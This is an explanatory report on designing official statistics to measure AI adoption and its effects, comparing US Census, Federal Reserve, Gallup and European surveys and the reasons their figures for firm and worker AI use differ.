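# Designing official statistics to track AI deployment and its harms

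## What official statistics are and what a paired survey is

Official statistics are figures that government statistical agencies produce under rules on method, confidentiality and independence. Examples include the unemployment rate and the population count from a census. Agencies in several countries now also collect figures on how many businesses use artificial intelligence, what they use it for, and how it affects their staff. Firms answer some of these questions and individuals answer others, and the two sets of answers differ widely.

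In late 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (which produces text or images on request) in their jobs, and about 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), takes these figures from three surveys. Only one of them, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), comes from a statistical agency. All three figures can be true because each measures something different.

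| Figure | Survey | Who answers | Share of what | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | BTOS, Census Bureau, December 2025 | Someone answering for the business | Firms | AI in any business function |
| 41% | Real-Time Population Survey, university researchers, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers | Generative AI used for the job |
| 78% | Survey of Business Uncertainty, Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Executives | Workers, classed by their employer | Seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning |
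| 54% | The same Atlanta Fed survey | Executives | Workers, classed by their employer | Large language models only |

A firm with robots or autonomous vehicles counts toward the 78% even if nobody there has used a chatbot. The 54% excludes such firms, so it is the fairer figure to compare with the 41%.

### Who produces official statistics

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System* (2024) counts more than 100 US federal agencies, units and programmes with some statistical activity. Its *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) sets out four legal duties for a smaller group of 16 recognised agencies and units: to publish relevant and timely figures, to be accurate, to be objective, and to keep answers confidential and use them only for statistics. A chief statistician in the White House budget office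 coordinates the system.

Two agencies matter most for statistics on business and work. The Census Bureau, which Congress set up in 1902, is now the largest federal statistical agency. Its surveys include the BTOS and the more detailed Annual Business Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly household survey called the Current Population Survey (CPS), and the payroll job count, which comes from a monthly employer survey called Current Employment Statistics (CES).

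Private firms also poll businesses and workers about AI, often faster than statistical agencies do. One way official surveys differ from most of these polls is in how they choose respondents. A statistical agency normally draws a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Statisticians can use those chances to calculate how far an estimate is likely to be off because of random sampling. In an example from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), an estimate of 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point has a 90% confidence interval of 49.2% to 50.8%. The same calculation for a poll of volunteers requires further assumptions, because nobody knows how likely any given person was to take part.

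Agencies also publish their methods, including the formulas for weights and the conditions under which they withhold a figure. Beech (2026) writes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that private AI surveys vary so much in method, sample and definition that comparing them is nearly impossible, and that they may reflect the interests of the companies behind them.

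A 2002 law bars statistical agencies from using answers collected in confidence for anything but statistics, and sets fines and other penalties for staff who disclose them. A regulation in force since December 2024 requires the agencies to stay separate from the policymaking and law enforcement arms of their parent departments, and inspectors general can begin the first compliance reviews on 10 December 2026. These protections could matter a good deal for AI, because a company has little reason to describe a failure of its own software to an office that might pass the answer to a regulator.

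Official series are also supposed to last, because repeating a question for decades gives users a trend as well as a snapshot. The AI figures do not have that advantage yet. The Census Bureau started the BTOS in 2022, added AI questions in 2023 and reworded them in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, not just "in producing goods or services". The survey also lost six weeks of data to the federal shutdown that autumn. The Bureau still classes the BTOS as an experimental product, and businesses may decline to answer it, so its figures can follow all the rules for official statistics and still be unreliable.

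### The working vocabulary

The BTOS illustrates most of the terms needed to compare surveys. A *sampling frame* is the list from which statisticians draw the sample. The BTOS uses the 2023 edition of the Business Register, the Census Bureau's list of employers, minus farms, railroads, private households, public administration and a few other groups. The *unit of analysis* is what a percentage is a share of, which is firms in the BTOS and people in the Real-Time Population Survey. The *reference period* is the time a question covers. In the BTOS it is the previous two weeks, so a firm that tried AI in the spring and gave it up counts as a non-user by the autumn.

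The *response rate* is the share of eligible sampled units that complete the survey. For the BTOS, the Census Bureau divides the number of respondents by the number of respondents plus nonrespondents, and it counts a business as a respondent if it answers at least one question. In the winter of 2025–26, the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau's analysis of the results, reports a response rate of around 10%, or about 117,000 businesses.

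*Weighting* makes some answers count for more than others, so that the sample resembles the population. The Census Bureau multiplies each business's basic sample weight by two correction factors, one for its state and size class and one for its sector and size class. If only half the sampled businesses in a group reply, each reply from that group counts roughly double. This corrects for uneven response across states, sectors and size classes. But if keen AI users are more likely to reply than other businesses of the same size, state and sector, they will still be overrepresented.

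Leaving out weights can mislead just as badly. If every respondent to the Atlanta Fed survey counts equally, 69% are at firms that use AI. That figure is not an estimate for all US firms, because only 38% of respondents are at firms with fewer than 50 employees, while 95% of US firms are that small.

A *revision* is a change to a published estimate after more data or a better method arrives. A *benchmark* is a near-complete count, usually from administrative records (data that government collects to run its programmes), to which statisticians periodically adjust a survey estimate. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its payroll job count once a year to match unemployment insurance tax filings, which the law requires of nearly every employer, and in doing so revises job figures it has already published. AI use has no comparable benchmark because employers do not report it in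 tax filings.

### Three rates from one economy

In a hypothetical group of ten firms with 100 workers, one firm has 73 workers and the other nine have three each. The big firm and one of the small ones use AI. At the big firm, 36 workers use it themselves, and at the small adopter, two do. Three more workers use it at firms whose owners would report no AI use.

The *firm-weighted rate* is the share of firms that use AI, which here is two in ten, or 20%. The *employment-weighted rate* is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, so large firms count for more. Here it is 76 workers in 100, or 76%. The *person rate* is the share of workers who use AI themselves, which here is 41%. These rates differ by as much as 56 points even though everyone in this economy answered correctly.

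The real American economy is lopsided enough to produce gaps of this kind. According to the official figures that Allen uses, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but account for 56% of employment. Large firms are also the most likely to adopt AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with under 20% of firms with four or fewer. The overall firm-weighted rate was 19.8% on 3 May 2026.

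But weighting explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. Bonney and colleagues calculated both rates from the same BTOS answers and got 18% weighted by firm and 32% weighted by employment. The other 46 points must come from differences in which technologies each survey counts, who answers, and which firms reply.

If people use AI only at firms that report using it, the person rate cannot exceed the employment-weighted rate, and it can be lower because not everyone at an adopting firm has to use AI. This is why Allen treats the Atlanta Fed figure as an upper bound on workers' access to AI. The bound can fail when people use AI at non-adopting firms, as three workers in the toy economy do. This also happens in real firms. In the BTOS supplement, workers used AI for work tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used AI in a business function.

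Those 23% of firms employ 41% of workers, which matches the 41% in the opening figures only by coincidence. The first 41% is the share of workers at firms where some staff use AI, while the opening figure is the share of workers who use generative AI themselves. Both could be true of the same workforce only if practically everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did, which is hard to believe. Part of the explanation may be that a survey of individuals can reach civil servants and the self-employed, whom the BTOS leaves out. Another part may be that the person answering for a firm does not know what colleagues do at their desks.

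### Four things to measure

"AI adoption" can refer to several things that agencies would have to measure separately. AI *use* is a person using AI for a task, such as drafting a letter with a chatbot or searching a long document. AI *deployment* is an organisation building AI into one of its functions, such as marketing or customer service. Bonney and colleagues found in the BTOS supplement that either can happen without the other. Deployment also tends to be narrow. Of the firms that used AI, 57% had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

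An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Near misses need to be counted separately. If a screening tool wrongly rejects a thousand job applicants, that may be one incident with a thousand victims, few of whom know that software made the decision. So a statistician has to decide whether to count events or people harmed, and whom to ask.

*Effects on jobs* are changes in employment, pay, hours or tasks caused by AI. They are the hardest to observe because they depend on a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which managers can have beliefs about but cannot see. In the BTOS supplement, 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) argues that such reports cannot show the full effect, partly because a firm's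 staffing also depends on what its customers, suppliers and competitors do with AI. It calls for separate measures of adoption, of what workers do on the job, and of employment by occupation.

### Three ways to pair surveys

A paired survey consists of a firm-side survey, in which someone answers for a business, and a person-side survey, in which individuals answer for themselves, designed so that their results can be compared. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, instead compared two existing surveys that were not designed as a pair. It plotted generative AI use, as workers reported it in face-to-face interviews, against AI use, as IT managers reported it in an online business survey. Slovenian firms reported about as much AI use as firms in Germany and Austria, while Slovenian workers reported roughly half as much use as workers in those countries. But the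 two surveys differed in the technology they covered, who answered and how, so the plot doesn't show how much of that gap is real.

One way to build in the comparison is to ask the same questions of two independent samples, one of firms and one of people. The respondents aren't linked to each other, so researchers compare averages, either for all firms and all workers or for firms and workers in the same industry. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives and employees separately. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

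Another way is to sample workplaces, interview a manager at each, and then question some of the staff. Britain ran a series of workplace surveys from 1980 to 2011. The last of them, *The 2011 Workplace Employment Relations Study*, collected answers from managers at 2,680 workplaces, from 1,002 worker representatives and from 21,981 employees, or about eight employees per workplace. According to the UK Data Service, each workplace in the 2004 round had a unique identifier that links its manager's answers to those of its employees. An analyst can therefore see whether managers and employees disagree about the same workplace, as well as whether they disagree on average. By February 2023 NIESR, a British economic research institute, was listing an options paper for a new survey of this type.

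The remaining way is to run separate surveys and join them through government records that show who works where. Denmark has such records, and the review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes how Humlum and Vestergaard linked them to two surveys on AI chatbots. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered about 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations. The records supplied earnings and tenure, so the surveys did not need to collect them. A survey of firms could be linked to the same records through the employer's entry.

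The United States has some of what this requires. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme uses Social Security numbers to follow workers from one employer to the next, but its data lag by four to six months and don't include occupation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Bureau can also link its business surveys to records of those businesses' employment over time. As of August 2026, however, Beech had found nothing that linked firms' answers about AI to what happened to their workers' jobs or pay, although the Bureau holds both kinds of data.

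## Surveys that ask firms about AI

The Census Bureau built the BTOS to follow business conditions quickly, and AI is a small part of it. The survey grew out of the Small Business Pulse Survey, which the Bureau ran during the coronavirus pandemic, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The BTOS covered only single-location businesses until September 2023, when the Bureau added businesses with several locations and began asking about AI. The questionnaire has 24 questions, most of them on matters such as revenue, hiring and demand. It takes the average respondent about nine minutes, according to the estimate in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

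### How the BTOS works

Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of roughly 200,000. It first sorts the sample by sector, state, metropolitan area and payroll so that each panel is a similar cross-section of American business. Every two weeks it sends the questionnaire to one panel, so each firm receives it every 12 weeks for a year. The first invitation comes by letter or email and later ones by email only. Each round closes on a Sunday night, and late answers don't count. Allen found an average of about 20,000 answers per round in the last four rounds of 2025.

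Successive rounds go to different firms, so the published rate can change even when no firm has changed its behaviour. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the Census figures, puts AI use at 18.9% of firms for the two weeks ending 25 January 2026 and 17.5% for the next two weeks. The apparent fall was a difference between two panels of firms. The panel with the 17.5% rate had a rate of 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, so its use had risen slightly. Allen smooths out these differences by averaging four rounds at a time. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six, which includes every panel once.

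Estimates of AI use are less reliable for large firms than for all firms. The Bureau samples the same fraction of businesses in every state and sector, and most firms are very small, so the sample includes few large ones. Only 2.2% of the answers in late 2025 came from firms with 250 or more employees, or about 440 per round. If 40% of such firms use AI, random sampling alone gives a single round's estimate a standard error of more than two percentage points. The Bureau's correction for nonresponse also uses only three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. A firm with 25 employees and one with 25,000 fall into the same class, so if the largest firms reply less often than mid-sized ones, the weights will not correct for it.

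New businesses enter the survey late. For the sample that ran from July 2025 to July 2026, the Bureau selected firms from its 2023 register and used later records only to remove those that had closed or fallen out of scope. The sample could not include a firm founded in 2024. Yotzov and colleagues found in their own surveys that younger firms use AI more, so missing new firms probably lowers the BTOS rate a little.

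The invitation goes to the business, and the Bureau's published methodology doesn't specify the job title of the person who fills in the form. At a three-person plumbing company that person may well be the owner, who knows everything the company does, but at a large firm it may be someone in accounts who doesn't know what the marketing department does.

### One question, three wordings

From September 2023 the AI question asked whether the business had used artificial intelligence "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The Bureau gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether the business expected to use AI in the next six months. Respondents could say they did not know.

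The Bureau worded the end of the question narrowly to catch significant uses of AI and leave out simple ones, such as drafting an email. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, on this measure, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025.

Firms use AI for a lot of work that is not, strictly, producing goods or services. A furniture maker that writes its advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the original question. On 17 November 2025, when collection resumed after the federal shutdown, the Bureau changed the question's ending to "in any of its business functions". In the first round under the new wording, 17.3% of firms answered yes.

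Almost all of that jump must come from the change in wording. The rate rose by 3.9 points over the year to September 2025. At that pace, it would have risen by less than a point in the roughly two months between the last round with the old wording and the first with the new. This estimate is rough, because the shutdown left no readings in between and growth may have sped up.

The sector figures are consistent with this. Allen's calculations imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional, scientific and technical services. A consultancy that drafts reports with AI is using it to produce the service it sells, so it could already say yes to the old question. A manufacturer is more likely to use AI in the office than on the production line, so the old question was more likely to miss it.

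The old wording also contributed to a claim that large firms were losing interest in AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management used BTOS data for a chart titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. The rate for firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14% to around 12%. Willison redid the chart a year later. Under the broader wording, about 30% of firms that size were using AI by February 2026 and about 40% by October. The use of AI in production may have dipped, but that was a poor guide to whether large firms were losing interest in AI.

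In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order of 29 September. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that the order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Since 19 October the BTOS has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term was formerly artificial intelligence. The Bureau also replaced the November 2025 examples, which were technologies such as voice recognition, with uses such as marketing, customer service, forecasting, pricing and quality control. The new examples could remind people of AI use they would otherwise forget, while the unfamiliar name could confuse them, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

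The overall rate has barely changed so far. It was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. However, the share of firms answering "do not know" has risen. It was 10–11% at the end of 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) put it at 13.9% in early December, while noting that nobody had established a link to the new name.

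### Use by size and sector

The 25.0% reading was still the latest at the start of December 2026, when Goldman Sachs economists used it in a report on AI adoption. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds that 28.2% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. That share should include most current users, because the Bureau asks businesses whether they will be using AI, not whether they will start. Actual use was recently 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months before, although their forecasts for the first half of 2025 were about right.

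Willison's averages for the six rounds up to 4 October 2026, all under the November 2025 wording, show how use varies with size.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies little with firm size below 50 employees, then rises steeply. Under the old wording of the survey question, the smallest and largest firms both had higher rates of use than those in the middle. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so the overall rate stays close to the rate for very small businesses, whatever large employers do.

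AI use varies more by sector than by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau reported that 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI in spring 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. At the end of 2025, the share was 8% among hotels and restaurants. By December 2026, it was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Sector averages can hide large differences between industries. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, although the Bureau counts both under health care and social assistance. The Bureau counts drug companies, which are probably heavy users, under manufacturing. The rate for professional services combines law firms with engineering firms and advertising agencies.

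### The annual, European and executive surveys

The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey is slower than the BTOS but more detailed. It covers business demographics, research and development, innovation, and critical and emerging technologies, according to The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026). In 2026 the Bureau moved to merge its separate survey of business research spending into the Annual Business Survey. The Federal Register notice of that change, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), estimates that about 230,000 businesses will each spend around an hour and 17 minutes on the form. That is more than eight times as long as the BTOS takes, which leaves room for questions about what a technology does and what it costs.

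Results from the annual survey also arrive long after the questions are asked, too slowly to keep up with AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite research using the 2019 round, which found that 3% of firms and 13% of workers used AI. Because firms answered the survey, the 13% is best read as the share of workers at firms that use AI. Yotzov and colleagues report that the BTOS put the same two measures at 5% and 9% in early 2024. The two surveys used different questions, so the figures can't reliably show a trend, but AI use may have become less concentrated in the largest companies over those years.

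Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys only firms with at least ten staff, and found that 20% of them used AI in 2025. Its questionnaire lists specific technologies instead of asking about AI in general. Respondents therefore don't have to decide whether a piece of software counts as AI, which helps firms in different countries and languages understand the question the same way. But a list goes out of date. The ten-person threshold would matter less in the United States, where firms with 5 to 19 employees use AI about as often as the smallest firms.

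Central banks instead question standing panels of senior managers every month or quarter. Yotzov and colleagues put similar AI questions to four panels. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank run three of them, and Macquarie University in Australia runs the fourth. In the United States and Britain, staff telephone each candidate to confirm the person's position and company before adding them. The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England do not pay their members, which Yotzov and colleagues consider a strength because paid online surveys of executives attract impostors. One study they cite found that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents.

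About 70% of the American respondents and over 90% of the British ones are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They can describe the whole company, including its budget and plans, better than whichever employee opens an email from the Census Bureau. But few chief executives watch how junior staff work. Allen also suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use to show they are pursuing efficiency.

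| Survey | Who answers | What the question covers | Scale | A published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Whoever replies for the business | AI in any business function, past two weeks | About 20,000 answers every two weeks | 25.0% of firms, November 2026 |
| Annual Business Survey | Someone answering for the business | AI among other emerging technologies | About 230,000 businesses a year | 3% of firms, 2019 |
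| Eurostat enterprise survey | Someone answering for the enterprise | A list of AI technologies | EU enterprises with ten or more staff | 20% of enterprises, 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey | Mostly senior managers | Seven categories of technology | About 1,000 answers a month | 78%, employment-weighted, November 2025 |

The Atlanta Fed panel leans towards larger companies, which suits an employment-weighted rate, but it is small. In November 2025, about 280 of its 1,032 answers came from firms with 250 or more employees. A single BTOS round collects about 440 answers from firms of that size, even though they make up a much smaller share of its sample.

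Unlike the BTOS, the executive panels have been checked against outside figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that their survey measures closely matched national aggregates, and British executives' answers on sales and employment agree with their companies' accounts. This is good evidence that the panels do consist of managers at real firms. It doesn't show that their answers on AI are accurate, because there are no accounts to check them against.

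Surveys of British firms give very different figures for AI adoption. Yotzov and colleagues list an official survey that put AI use at 9% of firms in 2023, a study that found 25% had made specific investments in AI by 2024, and an Institute of Directors survey that put use at 49% in 2025. Some of the difference is growth, but investing in AI is a stricter test than using it, and the Institute's members are not a cross-section of British firms.

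### What the person answering can see

Firm surveys work best for questions about decisions that managers make. A manager usually knows whether the company uses AI in customer service, what it pays for the software and whether it plans to buy more. Surveys of workers could not collect this reliably, because most employees never see the contract. The Census Bureau's 2025–26 AI supplement covered 15 business functions, along with training and changes to workflow. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, combines a survey with in-depth interviews and covers spending on AI, the business areas that use it, the share of staff who use it and planned investment.

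Managers are less reliable on the share of staff who use AI, which few companies count. The core BTOS question avoids this problem because it requires only a yes or no. As a result, a firm with one small pilot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

Payment data approximate firms' spending on AI without a survey. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), when the BTOS rate was about 24%. The payment series appears to come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, so it would describe Ramp's customers, who are unlikely to be typical firms. Payment records also leave out free chatbots and include unused subscriptions. Managers answering the BTOS can count free tools and exclude unused ones, but only if they know about them.

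The "do not know" answers partly measure that ignorance. They also lower the headline rate, because the Bureau keeps them in the denominator. If 25% of firms say yes and 13.9% do not know, then 29% of the firms that gave a definite answer use AI. If every unsure firm used AI, the rate would be 39%. Nobody knows what the unsure firms are doing, so neither figure is a better estimate than 25%, but the range is much wider than the sampling error the Bureau publishes.

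Managers who are wrong without knowing it are harder to deal with. Earlier Census research, which Allen cites, concluded that most respondents who lack the knowledge choose "do not know". That is less reassuring about an owner who says no in good faith, unaware that two employees write their emails with a chatbot. Industry surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of workplace AI use that managers had not approved or did not know about. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report so much AI use. That argument is stronger for large companies with an AI policy than for the small firms that dominate the BTOS.

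### Changes proposed for the BTOS

In September 2026 the Census Bureau asked for public comments on further changes to the survey, according to Learn Laws' summary of the Federal Register notice. The Bureau proposed repeating the AI supplement with small adjustments and adding a core question on business uncertainty. It had put both through cognitive testing, in which people talk through how they understand a question. It would also move three AI questions into the core survey: one on the use of generative AI, one on AI's effect on the total number of employees, and a new one on its effect on new employees. The White House budget office has to approve the changes.

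Moving these questions would give researchers a regular series on topics that the Bureau has so far covered in two supplements, two years apart. The Bureau is also considering publishing supplement results more than once a year, though less often than every two weeks. Asking the questions in every round would allow that, because answers from small groups of firms could be pooled across several rounds until there were enough to publish.

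To keep the form short, the Bureau plans to put the three questions only to firms that have already said they use AI. At some firms, staff use AI but the firm has not put it into any business function. These firms can truthfully answer no to the core question, and would then not be asked about generative AI. Firms that answer "do not know" would not be asked either, though they might have been able to answer a more concrete question about chatbots. The Bureau could avoid both problems by asking every firm about generative AI and keeping the filter for the two questions about employees.

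## Surveys that ask people about AI

An employer's answer to the BTOS may leave out an employee who writes emails with a chatbot, but she can report her own use in a survey of workers. In the Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey of March 2026, about 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. That spring, about 20% of firms told the Bureau that they used AI.

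### The household pulse survey

Of the 11 tasks, the most common was searching for information or technical help, with 37% of workers having used AI for it. Writing and generating ideas followed at 32% each. The questionnaire described AI as the ability of computer systems to do things that usually take human intelligence, and gave the same examples as the first BTOS question on AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition.

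The U.S. Census Bureau drew a random sample of about 136,000 households for its Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (*New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). The sample came from the Master Address File, the Bureau's list of the country's home addresses. The Bureau invited people by letter to fill in a form online, and those without internet access could answer by phone. Like the BTOS, the survey is an experimental product.

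The Bureau chose that sample size on the assumption that 10% of households would reply. The U.S. Census Bureau's *OMB Information Collection Request* for the March round based this rate on earlier rounds, and the Bureau's filing for the July to November 2026 rounds used it again. At that rate, about 13,600 households would have answered, which is plenty for a national estimate if the people who replied were like those who did not.

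AI users may have been more likely to reply than other workers. Nobody has shown this, but people mostly answer the survey online, which gives some reason to suspect it. Suppose that 45% of workers had used AI, and that 12% of them replied but only 8% of everyone else did. The overall response rate would be about 10%, as planned, but the survey would show that 55% had used AI. As with the BTOS, weighting would correct this only partly at best.

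In 2025 the Bureau paid a panel of about 29,000 households and surveyed them repeatedly. In March 2026 it stopped the payments and began drawing a new sample for each round, which it expected to cost less and produce results faster. However, the Bureau can no longer track when the same person starts or stops using AI.

The polling company Gallup still has a panel of this kind. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 of its members from 2023 to early 2026. The share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from under 10% to over 27%, and most of the growth after 2024 came from occasional users who became frequent ones. Surveys that draw a new sample each time could show the same rise, but not whether the new frequent users had been occasional users or had never tried AI.

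### Matching the time window

The most widely cited US estimate of the share of people who use AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used to track generative AI every quarter since August 2024. They ask employed people aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 41% said yes, 14 percentage points below the Census figure.

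Most of the gap between the two surveys disappears when they cover the same period. In the Census Bureau's survey, 55% of workers said they had used AI. Of those, 24% had used it every day in the last week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. About 38% of all workers had therefore used AI in the last week, and about 13% had used it daily. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the November rates were 35% in the last week and 12% daily.

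The four months between the surveys probably explain much of the remaining difference. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts last-week use in the Real-Time Population Survey at 39% by the second quarter of 2026. If use rose steadily in between, it would have been about 38% in March, the same as the Census figure.

The two surveys still differ in the share of workers who use AI for work only occasionally, which was about 16% in the Census survey and 5.5% in the Real-Time Population Survey in November. Someone who once had a chatbot summarise a long report would probably tick "summarize information" on a list of tasks but might well answer no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

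The close match on weekly use is a little surprising, because the Census definition includes older technologies such as voice recognition and should produce a higher rate. The rates may match because people now think mainly of chatbots when they hear "artificial intelligence". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 3% search engines and 2% virtual assistants. Different errors in the two surveys may also have offset each other by chance.

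Gallup asks a third question, which is how often people use AI in their role, with answers from "daily" to "never". *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, the closest in time to the Census round. Gallup's latest figures, from August, are in *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026).

| Survey | Date | Any use | Weekly use | Daily use |
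|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census household pulse (AI) | March 2026 | 55% | 38%, at least once last week | 13% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (generative AI) | November 2025 | 41% | 35%, at least once last week | 12% |
| Gallup (AI) | February 2026 | 50%, a few times a year or more | 28%, a few times a week or more | 13% |
| Gallup (AI) | August 2026 | 53%, a few times a year or more | 32%, a few times a week or more | 16% |

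Gallup's weekly rate is lower than the others because "a few times a week" excludes people who use AI once a week. Daily use is the easiest to compare because a daily habit is easy to remember and hard to interpret in different ways. Gallup found 12% daily use in the autumn of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), the same as the Real-Time Population Survey that season. Daily use is also growing fast. A Gallup survey that Allen cites found 8% in mid-2025, half the rate of August 2026.

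The Federal Reserve added generative AI to its annual survey of household finances in October 2025 and found that one in four workers had used it on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later, the Real-Time Population Survey put the figure at 41%. Use cannot have grown that much in a month, so the difference must come from how the two surveys asked the question or whom they reached.

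### Opt-in panels and probability samples

The two surveys find their respondents very differently. The Real-Time Population Survey uses an opt-in panel, made up of people who signed up to take surveys. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The survey company Qualtrics has about 15 million members, recruited online, who receive $1.65 to $2.75 for each completed questionnaire. Qualtrics invites members so that the roughly 5,000 respondents in each round match the population on age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. The researchers then weight the answers to bring the sample closer to the CPS.

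The Federal Reserve's survey uses the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, whose members Ipsos recruits from a random sample of addresses. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that has polled Americans about AI on the same panel, notes that this method reduces self-selection. People cannot volunteer for the panel, so those who enjoy online surveys are no more likely to be invited.

Self-selection matters more for questions about AI than for most others. People who sign up online to answer questionnaires for money are probably more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education. If so, an opt-in panel will overstate AI use even when its demographics match the population's.

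Bick and colleagues respond to this problem with two comparisons. Their survey copies much of the CPS word for word, and its results closely match government surveys on hours worked, earnings, time with the current employer and working from home, none of which they used to choose respondents. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also agreed with a 2024 survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. The ChatGPT comparison is the better evidence, because a panel can have the right mix of earnings and job tenure and still contain too many chatbot users. But that comparison is more than two years old, and it covers use in general rather than at work. The CPS cannot provide a newer check until it asks about AI, which some people have proposed.

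Random recruitment doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, because it only determines who is invited, and people who don't respond may differ from those who do. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members it asked to take a survey in March 2026 did so. But the response rate falls to 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out.

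The sampling method alone does not explain the gap between the Federal Reserve's 25% and the 41%. Gallup also recruits its panel at random, and in late 2025 it found that 46% of employees used AI at least a few times a year. Gallup's question is broader than the Federal Reserve's, so all three results could be right. Researchers could measure how much the sampling method matters fairly cheaply by asking an opt-in panel and a random sample the same question in the same week.

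### The 2017 questions on app-based work

People can also misunderstand a question, and no sampling method can fix that. In May 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics added four questions to a CPS supplement on temporary and irregular work. It wanted to count people who found short jobs through a website or app that also handled the payment, such as drivers for ride-hailing companies. About 3.3% of workers said yes.

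That was far too many. When staff at the Bureau compared the answers with what people had said about their occupation and employer, they found that many respondents thought the question was about using a computer or an app at work. They recoded the answers by hand, and the estimate fell by about 70%, to 1.0%, or about 1.6 million people.

A small rate of misunderstanding was enough to cause this. Roughly 99% of workers did no app-based work, and if 2.3% of them wrongly answered yes, their answers would outnumber those of real app workers by more than two to one. The same error would matter much less for a common activity. If 40% of workers use AI and 2.3% of the others wrongly say that they do, the estimate would be only 1.4 points too high. For something uncommon, such as a rare use of AI or an injury caused by AI, false yes answers could again outnumber true ones.

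AI use is also harder to check than app-based work. A salaried bank manager is very unlikely to have found her job through a delivery app, so the Bureau could use her job title to correct her answer if she said she had. It could not tell from her title whether she uses a chatbot. If a question about AI confuses people, the agency may have to drop the results because it cannot correct them.

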